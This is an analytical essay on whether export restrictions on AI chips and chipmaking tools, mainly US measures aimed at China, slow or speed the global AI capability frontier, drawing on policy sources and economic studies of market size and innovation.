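# Do market restrictions on AI hardware slow or speed the global capability frontier?

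## The restrictions, the hardware supply chain and what "the frontier" means

Market restrictions on AI hardware are government limits on selling, renting or buying the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence, or the machines that manufacture those chips. The United States has imposed most of them, and China is the main target. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict the machines. China's government has added its own limits by discouraging or blocking some purchases of American chips. Debate about these measures is usually about whether they keep the United States ahead. Their effect on the global frontier is a separate question. The global frontier is the capability of the most advanced AI system in the world at a given date, whoever built it. A policy can keep one country ahead without slowing the frontier, and can even speed it up.

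### From chipmaking machine to trained model

An AI chip passes through firms in several countries before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia's H200, a processor that American policymakers have fought over since late 2025, is a good example.

The supply chain starts with the toolmakers, the firms that build chipmaking machines. In photolithography, a machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch material away or deposit new layers, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also print very fine patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research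 and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron lead in most other tools. China also has sizeable toolmakers, including Naura and AMEC, which are strong in etching and deposition but not in lithography.

The machines go to a factory owner, which for the H200 is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Its nearest rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, and SMIC runs the most advanced chip factories in China. Nvidia cannot easily move its orders elsewhere, because TSMC has tailored its recent manufacturing processes to Nvidia's designs.

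A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so the H200 carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron supply nearly all of it. Advanced packaging, most of which TSMC also does, joins the memory and processor on one base. Memory has become a tighter constraint over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, over two decades of Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit computing performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some experts therefore see HBM as a choke point for China's own AI chips.

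Nvidia designs chips but owns no factory. Its engineers design the H200 in California, using software that comes mainly from American firms. Nvidia sells the chip along with CUDA, the programming framework that most AI developers have learned to use. AMD is its main American competitor, Google designs chips for its own use, and Huawei leads in China. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel have been closing the technical gap with Nvidia, but not by enough to shift the market.

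A data centre holds thousands of finished chips wired together. American cloud companies own most of the largest data centres, but developers can rent the chips over a network from another continent, which later mattered a great deal to the restrictions. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or DeepSeek in China, uses the chips to train a model. They carry out enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, which gradually adjust the model's internal values until its outputs improve. The quality of the model depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Better methods can therefore make up for some missing hardware. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites DeepSeek as a developer that has done this and concludes that controls on chips alone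 will largely fail.

China also has leverage over this supply chain. It controls exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need, and it has used those controls in response to American ones. The Congressional Research Service records that in July 2025 the United States dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

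### The restrictions since 2019

Before 2018 American rules let firms all along the supply chain sell a range of products to China. That changed with measures against individual companies and machines. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. In 2020 the US claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced factory depends on such equipment, so the change cut Huawei off from TSMC. The legal basis was the foreign direct product rule, which allows American law to govern a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Chinese customer.

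The October 2022 rules applied to all of China and restricted advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but had slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second on the A800, against 600 on the A100). DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this loophole by judging chips on their total processing performance, which is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The department also limited performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then released the H20, which combines a total processing performance of about 2,400 with plenty of fast memory, making it well suited to running already-trained models. Further rules in 2024 covered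 high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.

US policy in 2025 both tightened and loosened restrictions. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales, and in August it approved them on condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, and a 25 per cent tariff followed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this last change to the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

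An American licence alone does not put a chip in a Chinese data centre, because Beijing can also obstruct the sale. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms it set in a 2020 antitrust review. The Congressional Research Service suggests that these moves may have been partly an attempt to bargain for technical disclosures or better chips.

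Approval to sell AI chips to China did not guarantee delivery in 2026. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips there, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent were among the approved buyers. But in November Nvidia disclosed that it was no longer shipping H200-generation chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

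In the same month the United States restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent one in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the details. A seller now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China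 or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, and a large training cluster has tens of thousands of chips, so the rule should catch any serious attempt to train a leading model on rented hardware. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

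Congress may soon write tighter limits into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing attacked them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. By mid-October the defence bill existed in two versions, which Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared: one that the full House had passed and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, came out in favour of the chip measures, and according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's was the last approval that the plan needed from lawmakers. The three bills would do the following:

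- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the part on servicing from a ban to a permission requirement.

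As of 4 December none of this was law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass, but Congress dropped a similar chip measure from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The restrictions have always been looser in practice than on paper. Besides redesigned and rented chips, the Congressional Research Service points to Chinese firms that stayed off the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment. It also notes that early signs of a coming rule may give buyers time to stockpile. Smuggling adds an unknown amount of hardware. Any estimate of the restrictions' effect therefore has to start from the computing power Chinese developers actually obtained, even though that is harder to determine than what the rules say.

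### Frontier, lead and level

American officials have said the controls are meant to sustain a lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development. Chatham House similarly describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time. Both descriptions concern the lead, meaning how far ahead in time the most advanced country is of the next, and the absolute level the restricted country reaches. Neither covers how fast the frontier itself moves, which is a separate quantity.

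To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose AI capability could be scored in points. Today the leading country's best system scores 100, the restricted country's best scores 90, and both gain 10 points a year. The leader scored 90 a year ago, so its lead is one year. Now suppose a restriction halves the restricted country's pace to 5 points a year. The table shows the position after two years and the time from today until the frontier reaches 160 points, an arbitrary mark for some very advanced system.

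| Case | Leader's pace (points a year) | Frontier after two years | Restricted country's level | Lead | Frontier reaches 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 120 | 110 | 1 year | in 6 years |
| Restriction slows only the restricted country | 10 | 120 | 100 | 2 years | in 6 years |
| Restriction also speeds up the leader | 12 | 124 | 100 | 2 years | in 5 years |
| Restriction also slows the leader | 9 | 118 | 100 | 2 years | in 6 years 8 months |

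The top row shows what would have happened without the restriction. Compared with it, the policy in the second row doubles the lead but doesn't change the frontier's speed. The restricted country's level still rises from 90 to 100, so it could be true both that Chinese AI is improving under the restrictions and that the restrictions are working.

In the two bottom rows the lead is again two years, because the leader passed 100 points at the same moment in every case. But the very advanced system arrives a year early in one and eight months late in the other. If the example ran for longer, the leads would differ by a month or two after four years, which is too little to measure with real AI systems. A longer American lead is therefore almost no evidence about whether the restrictions have slowed or sped up the frontier. The same is true of evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips.

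The example also depends on the restricted country staying behind. If its developers were at the frontier, or close enough to take it over, slowing them would affect the frontier directly. As long as American developers build the most capable systems, a restriction on China can change the frontier's speed only indirectly, and this might happen in three main ways. First, chip designers and toolmakers that lose Chinese sales may have less money for research and less reason to do it, which would slow improvement in the hardware that every frontier developer uses. Second, Chinese buyers and their domestic suppliers may respond to the loss of imports by innovating (forced substitution), which could add to the world's stock of chips and methods or bring a new contender to the frontier. Third, the chips kept out of China may go to other customers instead (redirection), including the American developers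 who are already ahead.

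## Three answers to the question and who gives them

Lost sales, forced substitution and redirection point to different answers about whether the global frontier slows, speeds up or hardly changes. Few people who argue about the controls in public put their view in those terms. Inferring a claim about the frontier from what they say usually requires an extra premise that they have had little reason to defend. The camps also overlap. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published authors on every side, and some critics of the controls hold parts of two answers.

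### Slower, because sellers lose money for research

Much of the chip industry argues that sales to China help pay for research, so losing them slows the improvement of chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, has set out this argument in detail. A chip firm spends heavily before it has anything to sell, then makes each additional chip fairly cheaply. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* cites estimates from the consultancy McKinsey that designing a chip for a 5-nanometre manufacturing process costs about $540 million, against $175 million for the older 10-nanometre process. The cost of building the factory rises about as steeply, from $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion.

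ITIF illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical firm that spends $400,000 upfront and $10,000 to make each unit, which it sells for about $14,500. Each sale contributes $4,500 towards the upfront cost, so the firm breaks even at 89 units. It makes a profit of $50,000 if it sells 100 units, but loses $62,500 if export controls shrink its market to 75. Its average cost per unit is also higher in the smaller market ($15,333 instead of $14,000), which leaves it less room to cut prices against a rival. ITIF then assumes the firm must spend 20 per cent of its revenue on research to stay competitive. That takes $2,900 from each sale and leaves only $1,600 towards the upfront cost, so the firm has to sell about 250 units to break even.

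The argument also requires research spending to follow revenue. American chip firms spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research in 2024, close to their ten-year average of 18.3 per cent. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) assumes that this share stays the same when sales fall, so every $100 of lost sales removes about $18 of research. ITIF considers this assumption cautious because it expects firms with falling revenue to cut the share as well. It estimates that if American chip firms lost all their Chinese sales, a far broader break than the actual controls, their research spending would fall by about a quarter.

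Marco Macchiavelli argues in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, an exchange of short essays about the controls, that American firms cannot easily make up for lost Chinese sales by selling to someone else. Macchiavelli, who teaches finance at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, cites New York Fed research in which suppliers' revenues and profits fell after the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that the loss may spread beyond China, because buyers in allied countries may also prefer suppliers whose products Washington is less likely to restrict later.

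The argument so far covers only American firms. ITIF expects the lost sales to go to firms in South Korea, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and China, which would reinvest the money and narrow the technological gap. The global frontier slows only if their additional research advances AI hardware less than the American research it replaces. That is plausible, because a firm several years behind the leaders spends much of its budget working out what they already know rather than extending what chips can do.

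René Haas comes closest to saying that the controls slow overall progress. He is the chief executive of Arm, which designs central processors that work alongside Nvidia's AI chips. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arm CEO Sides With Nvidia Against US Export Limits on China* (2025), Haas said in June 2025 that the controls threatened to slow technological advances overall. He said that narrowing access and forcing other ecosystems to grow up "makes the pie smaller". Haas accepts that the controls will produce new suppliers in China, which many people see as a reason to expect faster progress, but he still expects slower progress. Duplicated effort and a smaller market for each supplier would both slow progress.

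Haas and the chip designers have an obvious interest in the matter. SupplyChainBrain's *Arm CEO Sides With Nvidia Against U.S. Export Limits on China* quotes him describing Arm's footprint in China as "quite significant" and reports that he had stepped up his lobbying in Washington. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case at the time. Nvidia had just said that the April 2025 restrictions would cost it about $8 billion of Chinese revenue in one quarter, and Huang warned that Chinese competitors were taking its place.

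### Faster, because buyers who lose a supplier build another

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who was based in Shanghai during the first wave of restrictions, made an early and strong version of the opposite case in *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Wang starts with the failure of Chinese industrial policy. After 2006 Beijing spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on 16 technology "megaprojects" without appreciably improving the country's capabilities, and its later chip programmes mostly produced struggling companies. Private firms such as Huawei and Alibaba kept their distance from the state's plans. They wanted to compete abroad, so they bought the best components available, many of them American. Chinese chip suppliers therefore had government money but lacked the customers who would have pushed them to improve.

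Then the first Trump administration cut several of China's leading companies off from American technology. Huawei, which had plenty of cash, now had to find or create domestic suppliers. Wang compared it to NASA in the 1960s, which bought early integrated circuits for their performance, at almost any price, and so paid for much of the technology's early development. Small Chinese vendors that previously had no chance of selling to Huawei began to receive its money and technical help. Many also had the easier task of recreating something that already existed. Wang concluded that a decade of controls would probably leave China more advanced than it would have been without them.

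That is a claim about China's level, and Wang qualified it. In an interview with The Wire China from about the same time, he estimated that SMIC was around five years behind TSMC and found it hard to see Chinese companies leading in the short to medium term. He was optimistic about the longer term, partly because he believed chip technology was maturing, so fewer products would need the most advanced processes. He said Apple's iPhone had been the biggest source of demand for those processes, and he did not mention AI.

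By 2026 more evidence was available. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell report that Chinese firms supplied only 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The paper also cites a projection that domestic products would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Its explanation is close to Wang's. The government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results. The controls gave those companies their own reason to buy them, and their orders now fit what Chinese suppliers plan to make. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run, but think they are also encouraging original work in packaging, lithography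 and system design rather than reverse engineering.

The difference between original work and copying matters a good deal for the frontier. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* uses "design out" for replacing an American product with an alternative, and "design around" for inventing something that makes the American technology unnecessary. A Chinese etching machine that does the same job as an American one adds to the world's capacity to make chips but doesn't let anyone make a better chip. A new way of getting good results from many weaker chips could help every developer, including those with the best hardware.

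The clearest way restrictions could speed up the frontier is by prompting better AI methods. Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek Represents a Challenge to US Tech Oligopolies*, argues that the restrictions have spurred the innovation that allows Chinese firms to challenge American ones. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, credits them with improvements in efficiency. These improvements can spread to American companies, some of which use the models that Chinese developers release openly, as Wang (2025) notes in *2025 letter*. If a shortage of chips led a Chinese laboratory to develop and publish a training method that needs less compute, an American laboratory with ten times the hardware could use the same method to raise its own effective compute. A restriction meant to hold China back would then have sped up the leader.

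In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that tightening the rules would not help, because dependence on scarce resources drives Chinese developers and tighter controls deepen that dependence.

Many critics combine this argument with the one about lost research. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Matthew Eitel wrote that the controls appeared to be accelerating Chinese innovation while depriving American firms of the revenue they need to stay ahead. Wang likewise warned in his 2021 essay that American firms might lose ground as their sales dipped. Both effects shrink the American lead, but they push the global frontier in opposite directions, so someone who believes in both still has to say which is larger.

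### Little change, because the chips go to other buyers

Defenders of the controls tend to see them as a way of deciding who gets the hardware. In a statement on the website of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith calls computing power the factor most likely to decide the AI competition, because developers with more of it can train larger models and run more experiments. On this view, a ban on sales to China moves chips from one group of developers to another and hardly changes the total.

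An example with invented numbers shows how that could even speed up the frontier. Suppose that factories can make 100 AI chips this year. Without a restriction, Chinese companies would buy 20, the leading American laboratories 40 and everyone else 40, and all of them would like more. A ban frees the 20 Chinese chips. If the laboratories and the other remaining customers split these equally, the laboratories end up with 50 chips, a quarter more than before, and the chip designer loses no sales. But this result depends on the remaining customers wanting more chips. If they already had all they wanted, the laboratories would still have 40 chips and the designer would lose a fifth of its sales, which is the situation ITIF describes.

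For now, demand for AI chips exceeds supply. Holloway (2026), in *Arm CEO*, reports that Haas himself said in September 2026 that supply was holding back revenue from AI chips. This doesn't quite settle the matter, even for the chip designers. Factory owners decide how much capacity to build based on the orders they expect, so a lasting loss of Chinese demand could mean fewer factories some years later. Defenders can reply that demand elsewhere has grown fast enough to justify every factory the industry can build.

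If sellers keep their revenue, they can also keep their research budgets. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. In their reply to Macchiavelli in the CSIS exchange, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman concede that the controls cost American companies sales and profits, but they consider a firm's position relative to its competitors more important. They worry that suppliers in other countries will step in and help China reach the frontier faster, so they want allies to restrict the same goods.

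Defenders also deny that the controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency. The Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, well before the restrictions on Huawei. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Noahpinion that blaming the controls "gets the chronology backward". Beijing was already spending billions of dollars a year to end its reliance on the United States, and Miller saw no sign that the funding had increased or that the controls had taught Chinese officials anything they didn't know. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants both to buy advanced American chips and to build up its own industry, in which case selling it more chips would do little to discourage the buildup.

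Girishankar and Borman accept that controls encourage Chinese firms to design American products out. But they argue that the right comparison is with the progress China would have made without controls, and they believe the controls have "bought time". As evidence, they note that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips, and that Chinese-made chips remain behind despite enormous subsidies. They add that the time is useful only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

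The two sides can interpret the same event in opposite ways. When Huawei released a phone with advanced Chinese-made chips in 2023, Macchiavelli saw it as a sign that China was nearing the cutting edge. CEPA reports that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, responded to such claims by saying that the chip was years behind American ones and that the controls were therefore working. Both could be right, and we can't tell from the phone what Huawei would have achieved with free access to TSMC.

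Even a large Chinese effort may be too small to affect the frontier soon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but treats this total as less important than whether China can concentrate enough of its chips.

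Some writers on AI timelines reach the same answer from their forecasts. They expect American laboratories to build the most advanced systems first, so they think restrictions on China slow the runner-up. Supply-chain delays strengthen the argument for anyone who expects such systems soon. By one estimate, a change to the chip rules in 2025 would start to affect Chinese models in about 2027, and a change to the rules on chipmaking tools only around 2030. If the most advanced systems arrive before then, new restrictions on tools can hardly slow or speed their development.

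### What each answer predicts

People who agree about the effect of the controls can disagree about whether it is desirable. ITIF treats slower chip research as a harm, but someone who fears that AI is moving too fast for safety work could accept ITIF's reasoning and support the controls because they slow that research. Defenders of the controls are content with an unchanged frontier as long as the United States stays ahead, while someone who hoped for a general slowdown would be disappointed.

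The predictions themselves are easier to compare. Each column of the table assumes that the effect it describes is the largest one.

| | The frontier slows | The frontier speeds up | The frontier hardly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' research spending | Falls with lost Chinese sales | May fall, but by less than rivals' efforts add | Holds up, because other customers buy the chips |
| Rivals' innovation | Grows, but mostly repeats existing work | Grows well beyond what Beijing's plans would have achieved, and produces new methods | Grows much as it would have anyway, from far behind |
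| Chip allocation | Chinese orders disappear and factories eventually make fewer chips | China makes more of its own chips, which adds to world supply | Chips go to American and allied buyers, including the leading laboratories |
| Date of very advanced AI | Later | Earlier, especially over a decade or more | About the same, or slightly earlier |

Much of the disagreement over how a ban on Chinese sales affects sellers' research is about whether factory capacity or customer demand limits sales. If other buyers are waiting, the seller loses little revenue and the leading laboratories get more chips. Otherwise, the seller has less money for research and the laboratories get no additional chips. The answer could differ between chip designers and toolmakers, and it could change if the AI boom faded.

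Everyone agrees that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before the controls. Miller asks why a policy that had been failing would suddenly succeed, and Wang answers that it finally had willing customers. Beijing's recent discouragement of American chip purchases doesn't settle which of them is right. It fits Miller's view that the government was always going to do this, but it came after years of restrictions from which Chinese companies had learned the danger of relying on American suppliers.

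People also disagree about how far Chinese substitutes can go. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) grants that the controls would harm allied firms less if they could cripple Chinese chip production, but expresses doubt that they can. Defenders think the controls can at least keep Chinese production far behind. Chinese engineers would have to do more than catch up for the frontier to advance faster.

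The last premise concerns how long the contest over AI will last. Wang writes that if it ends within a few years, it barely matters whether the controls push Chinese companies to invent alternatives, because the alternatives will come too late. He doubts that it will end so neatly. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, and he counts chips as one of only two fields in which China is still substantially behind.

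## What economics finds about market size and innovation

ITIF's estimate of how much research chip firms would lose assumes that they spend a fixed share of their revenue on research. Economists have a theory of why research should follow sales, and they have measured how closely it does, though mostly in medicines and manufacturing. Most of this work supports a market-size effect, meaning that a firm innovates less when it expects to sell less. But estimates of the effect's strength differ more than tenfold, and competition between firms can cancel it.

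### Why expected sales drive research

Suppose a new chip design would cost $90 million to develop and would add $100 to the profit on each chip. Developing it makes sense for a firm that expects to sell a million chips, because it would gain $100 million, but not for one that expects to sell 800,000 and would gain only $80 million.

Real firms choose among many projects and start with the most promising. Each further dollar of research therefore adds less than the one before, and the firm does best to stop when the last dollar adds one dollar of expected profit. Let S be the firm's expected sales and R its research spending, and suppose that every doubling of R adds the same amount to the profit on each dollar of sales. Research then adds aS × ln R to profit, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant that reflects how productive research is. One more dollar of research adds aS/R.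 Setting that equal to one dollar gives R = aS, so the firm spends a fixed share of its expected sales on research. If a is 0.18, close to the share that American chip firms spend, a firm spends $18 billion on research when it expects sales of $100 billion and $14.4 billion when it expects $80 billion.

That matches ITIF's assumption, but it depends on the rule about doublings. If good projects run out sooner, research falls by less than sales do. Economists express the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in innovation divided by the percentage change in market size. With an elasticity of 0.5, a market 10 per cent smaller means about 5 per cent less innovation. ITIF in effect assumes an elasticity of 1 for research spending. The elasticity of innovation could be lower, because a firm that cuts back will drop its least promising projects first.

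Lost sales reduce both a firm's incentive to do research and the money it has to pay for it. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) points out that research would depend only on expected future profit if outside money cost firms no more than their own. When outside money costs more, current revenue matters too. A start-up, or a chip firm in a slump, may have more worthwhile projects than it can pay for, in which case losing sales reduces its research. A firm whose profits are several times its research budget can keep funding the research, but has less incentive to do so.

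The timing of a ban affects the seller's cash and its incentive to do research differently. A ban that everyone expects to end within a year reduces the seller's cash but leaves most of the incentive intact, because research that starts now leads to later sales. A permanent ban that begins in three years leaves cash intact until then but removes much of the incentive now. The US and Chinese governments have each changed their policies on Nvidia's sales in China several times, so Nvidia's incentive depends on what it expects them to allow several years ahead, which may have little to do with this quarter's licences.

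### Evidence from medicines and exports

Good products create large markets, so a correlation between sales and innovation is weak evidence that larger markets cause innovation. The most useful studies use changes in market size that have nothing to do with research. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boom. They sorted medicines into 33 categories and used household surveys to estimate the share of income each age group spent on each category. They held those shares fixed, so their measure of market size changed only with the size and income of the age groups. Between 1970 and 2000 the potential market grew for medicines that middle-aged people use and shrank for those that young people use, and approvals of new drugs moved in the same direction. A 1 per cent increase in the potential market led to about 4 per cent more new drugs,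 excluding generics.

The elasticity of 4 is so large because it is measured against the potential market, which counts only changes in population and income. Actual use of medicines grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, so Acemoglu and Linn conclude that new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual market size, an elasticity of about 1. The estimates are no longer statistically significant when antibiotics are excluded.

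A footnote in the same article matters more for AI chips. The main estimates compare drug categories with one another and remove anything that affected all drugs in the same period, so they show how firms divide their research between diseases rather than how much they do in total. In the footnote, Acemoglu and Linn also counted growth in the whole market, and the elasticity fell to 0.22 for new drugs in general and 0.41 for drugs with a new active ingredient. These figures are rough because other things were changing too, but they fit the idea that firms move researchers between projects much more readily than they expand research as a whole.

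The timing of the drug approvals points to incentives rather than cash. A drug typically reaches approval 10 to 15 years after research begins, yet approvals followed the size of the market at the time of approval or five years later. Firms must have been responding to markets they expected 10 to 20 years ahead, which could not have supplied the cash to start the research.

Dubois and colleagues found a much weaker response. They used sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate what each new drug would earn over its lifetime. They used population, national income and deaths from each type of disease to isolate changes in demand that new drugs hadn't caused. Their average elasticity was 0.23, with estimates from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the method. On these figures, one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion of additional lifetime revenue.

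Dubois and colleagues give several reasons why innovation might grow more slowly than the market. More firms enter a larger market and compete on price, which lowers the profit on each drug. Some firms duplicate one another's research, and firms make the easiest discoveries first. Dubois and colleagues consider an elasticity of 4 implausible because it seems to imply that each additional drug costs less to develop than the last. The fairer comparison is with the figure of about 1 for actual sales, but that is still four times their own estimate. Much of the earlier work they survey finds elasticities of around 0.5. Early clinical trials respond far more strongly, rising by 2.8 per cent for each 1 per cent of market growth in one American case. But many trials fail, so a large increase in trials can produce a much smaller increase in useful drugs.

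Evidence from exporters is closer to the case of a trade restriction. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, followed French manufacturers from 1995 to 2012. They recorded which products each firm initially sold to which countries, then measured how much those countries' imports of the same products from everywhere except France later changed. A firm with customers in a growing market thus gained demand for reasons outside its control. Its sales and employment rose almost at once, and its patents on new inventions rose two to five years later. A 1 per cent rise in export demand led to 62 more patents on the cautious estimate and 171 on the higher one, from a base of about 7,600. That is an elasticity of between 0.81 and 2.2.

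The entire increase in patenting came from firms that were already more productive than their industry's median. Less productive firms gained about as much in sales and employment but did not clearly patent more. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a growing market attracts new competitors, which take business mainly from weaker firms and so reduce what those firms can gain from innovating. The pattern is also evidence against a shortage of cash as the main explanation, since the weaker firms received more cash too and would presumably have spent some of it on research if a lack of money had been limiting them.

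| Study | What changed the market | Measure of innovation | Elasticity | Effect of a market 10 per cent smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn, between drug categories | Ageing of the US population | New drugs | About 1 (actual sales) | About 10 per cent less |
| Acemoglu and Linn, including growth of the whole market | Ageing and general growth | New drugs | 0.22 to 0.41 (potential sales) | 2 to 4 per cent less |
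| Dubois and colleagues | Population, income and disease in 14 countries | New drugs | 0.23 | About 2 per cent less |
| Aghion and colleagues | Demand in export markets | Patents on new inventions | 0.81 to 2.2 | 8 to 22 per cent less |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The French study compares firms within the same industry, so it shows what happens to one firm when its own market grows and its domestic rivals' markets don't. The lower estimates for medicines are closer to the effect of demand growing for every firm. The French figures are therefore the more natural guide to what Nvidia will do after losing Chinese customers. The lower figures are probably better for predicting how much slower AI hardware will improve worldwide, because other firms can take up some of the work that Nvidia drops.

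### Competition can offset market size

A restriction changes who competes with whom as well as how much each firm sells. Economists have disagreed for decades about how competition affects innovation. In 1942 Joseph Schumpeter linked faster innovation to markets dominated by a few large firms. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite, that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product because the product replaces one that is already profitable.

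Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, tested this on an industry much more like AI chips than medicines are. Intel and AMD sold 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers between 1993 and 2004. They built a model in which both firms set prices and research spending every quarter while consumers decide whether to replace their processors. They fitted the model to real prices, market shares and performance, then simulated the industry without AMD. In that simulation, Intel's processors improved 4.2 per cent faster, but prices were about 50 per cent higher and consumers were worse off by $12 billion a year.

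Intel innovates faster as a monopolist in this model because processors don't wear out. A monopolist competes with the processors it has already sold, so it must offer something better to sell more, and high margins make each of those sales worth more. Research spending by the whole industry doubled, from $830 million to $1,672 million a quarter, for a 4.2 per cent increase in the rate of innovation. The number of firms also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of research spending, but it does show that a large change in spending can accompany a small change in progress.

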